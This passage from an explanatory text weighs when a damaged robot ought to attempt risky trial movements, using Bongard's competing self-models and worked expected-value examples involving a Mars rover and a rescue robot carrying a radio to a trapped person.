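A robot using Bongard's competing models could also take the precaution of rejecting any trial movement that would be dangerous under even one plausible model. If one model has a sound leg and another has a cracked one, the robot would first try movements that are safe in both cases. It would learn more slowly, and it might eventually have to ask for help if no safe movement could show which model was right. The precaution also fails if none of the models includes the real damage.

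### When more risk is justified

If no people are nearby, a robot can't cause the most serious kind of harm, but that alone doesn't justify bold trials. The Mars rovers' engineers had no bystanders to protect, yet they proceeded very slowly because they had time to wait and couldn't replace a rover. Risk is easiest to justify when waiting would lose most of the benefit, as with the urgent medicine in the earlier example.

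Suppose each trial has a 2 per cent chance of permanently disabling a robot. Eight trials then have about a 15 per cent chance of disabling it. If the robot is a Mars rover worth 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 150 units. If the mission loses 1 unit for each month the rover goes without its drill, waiting 18 months for engineers to find a safer method means a loss of only 18 units, so the rover should wait.

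Now suppose the robot breaks a leg while carrying a radio to someone trapped in a collapsed building. Delivering the radio is worth 100 units. Nobody can retrieve the robot, so if it stays where it is, it will be lost and achieve nothing. If it has an 85 per cent chance of surviving its trials, and the search for a new gait works 80 per cent of the time when it does, the chance of delivering the radio is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent. The attempt is worth about 68 units, so the robot should begin at once.

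The answer can change as the robot gets closer to the trapped person. If it is crawling over loose rubble just above them, each trial might have a 1 per cent chance of dislodging a slab and causing 1,000 units of harm. Over eight trials, the expected harm is about 77 units, which is more than the attempt is worth. The robot should then stay still and switch on its radio, since the signal may reach the person from there.
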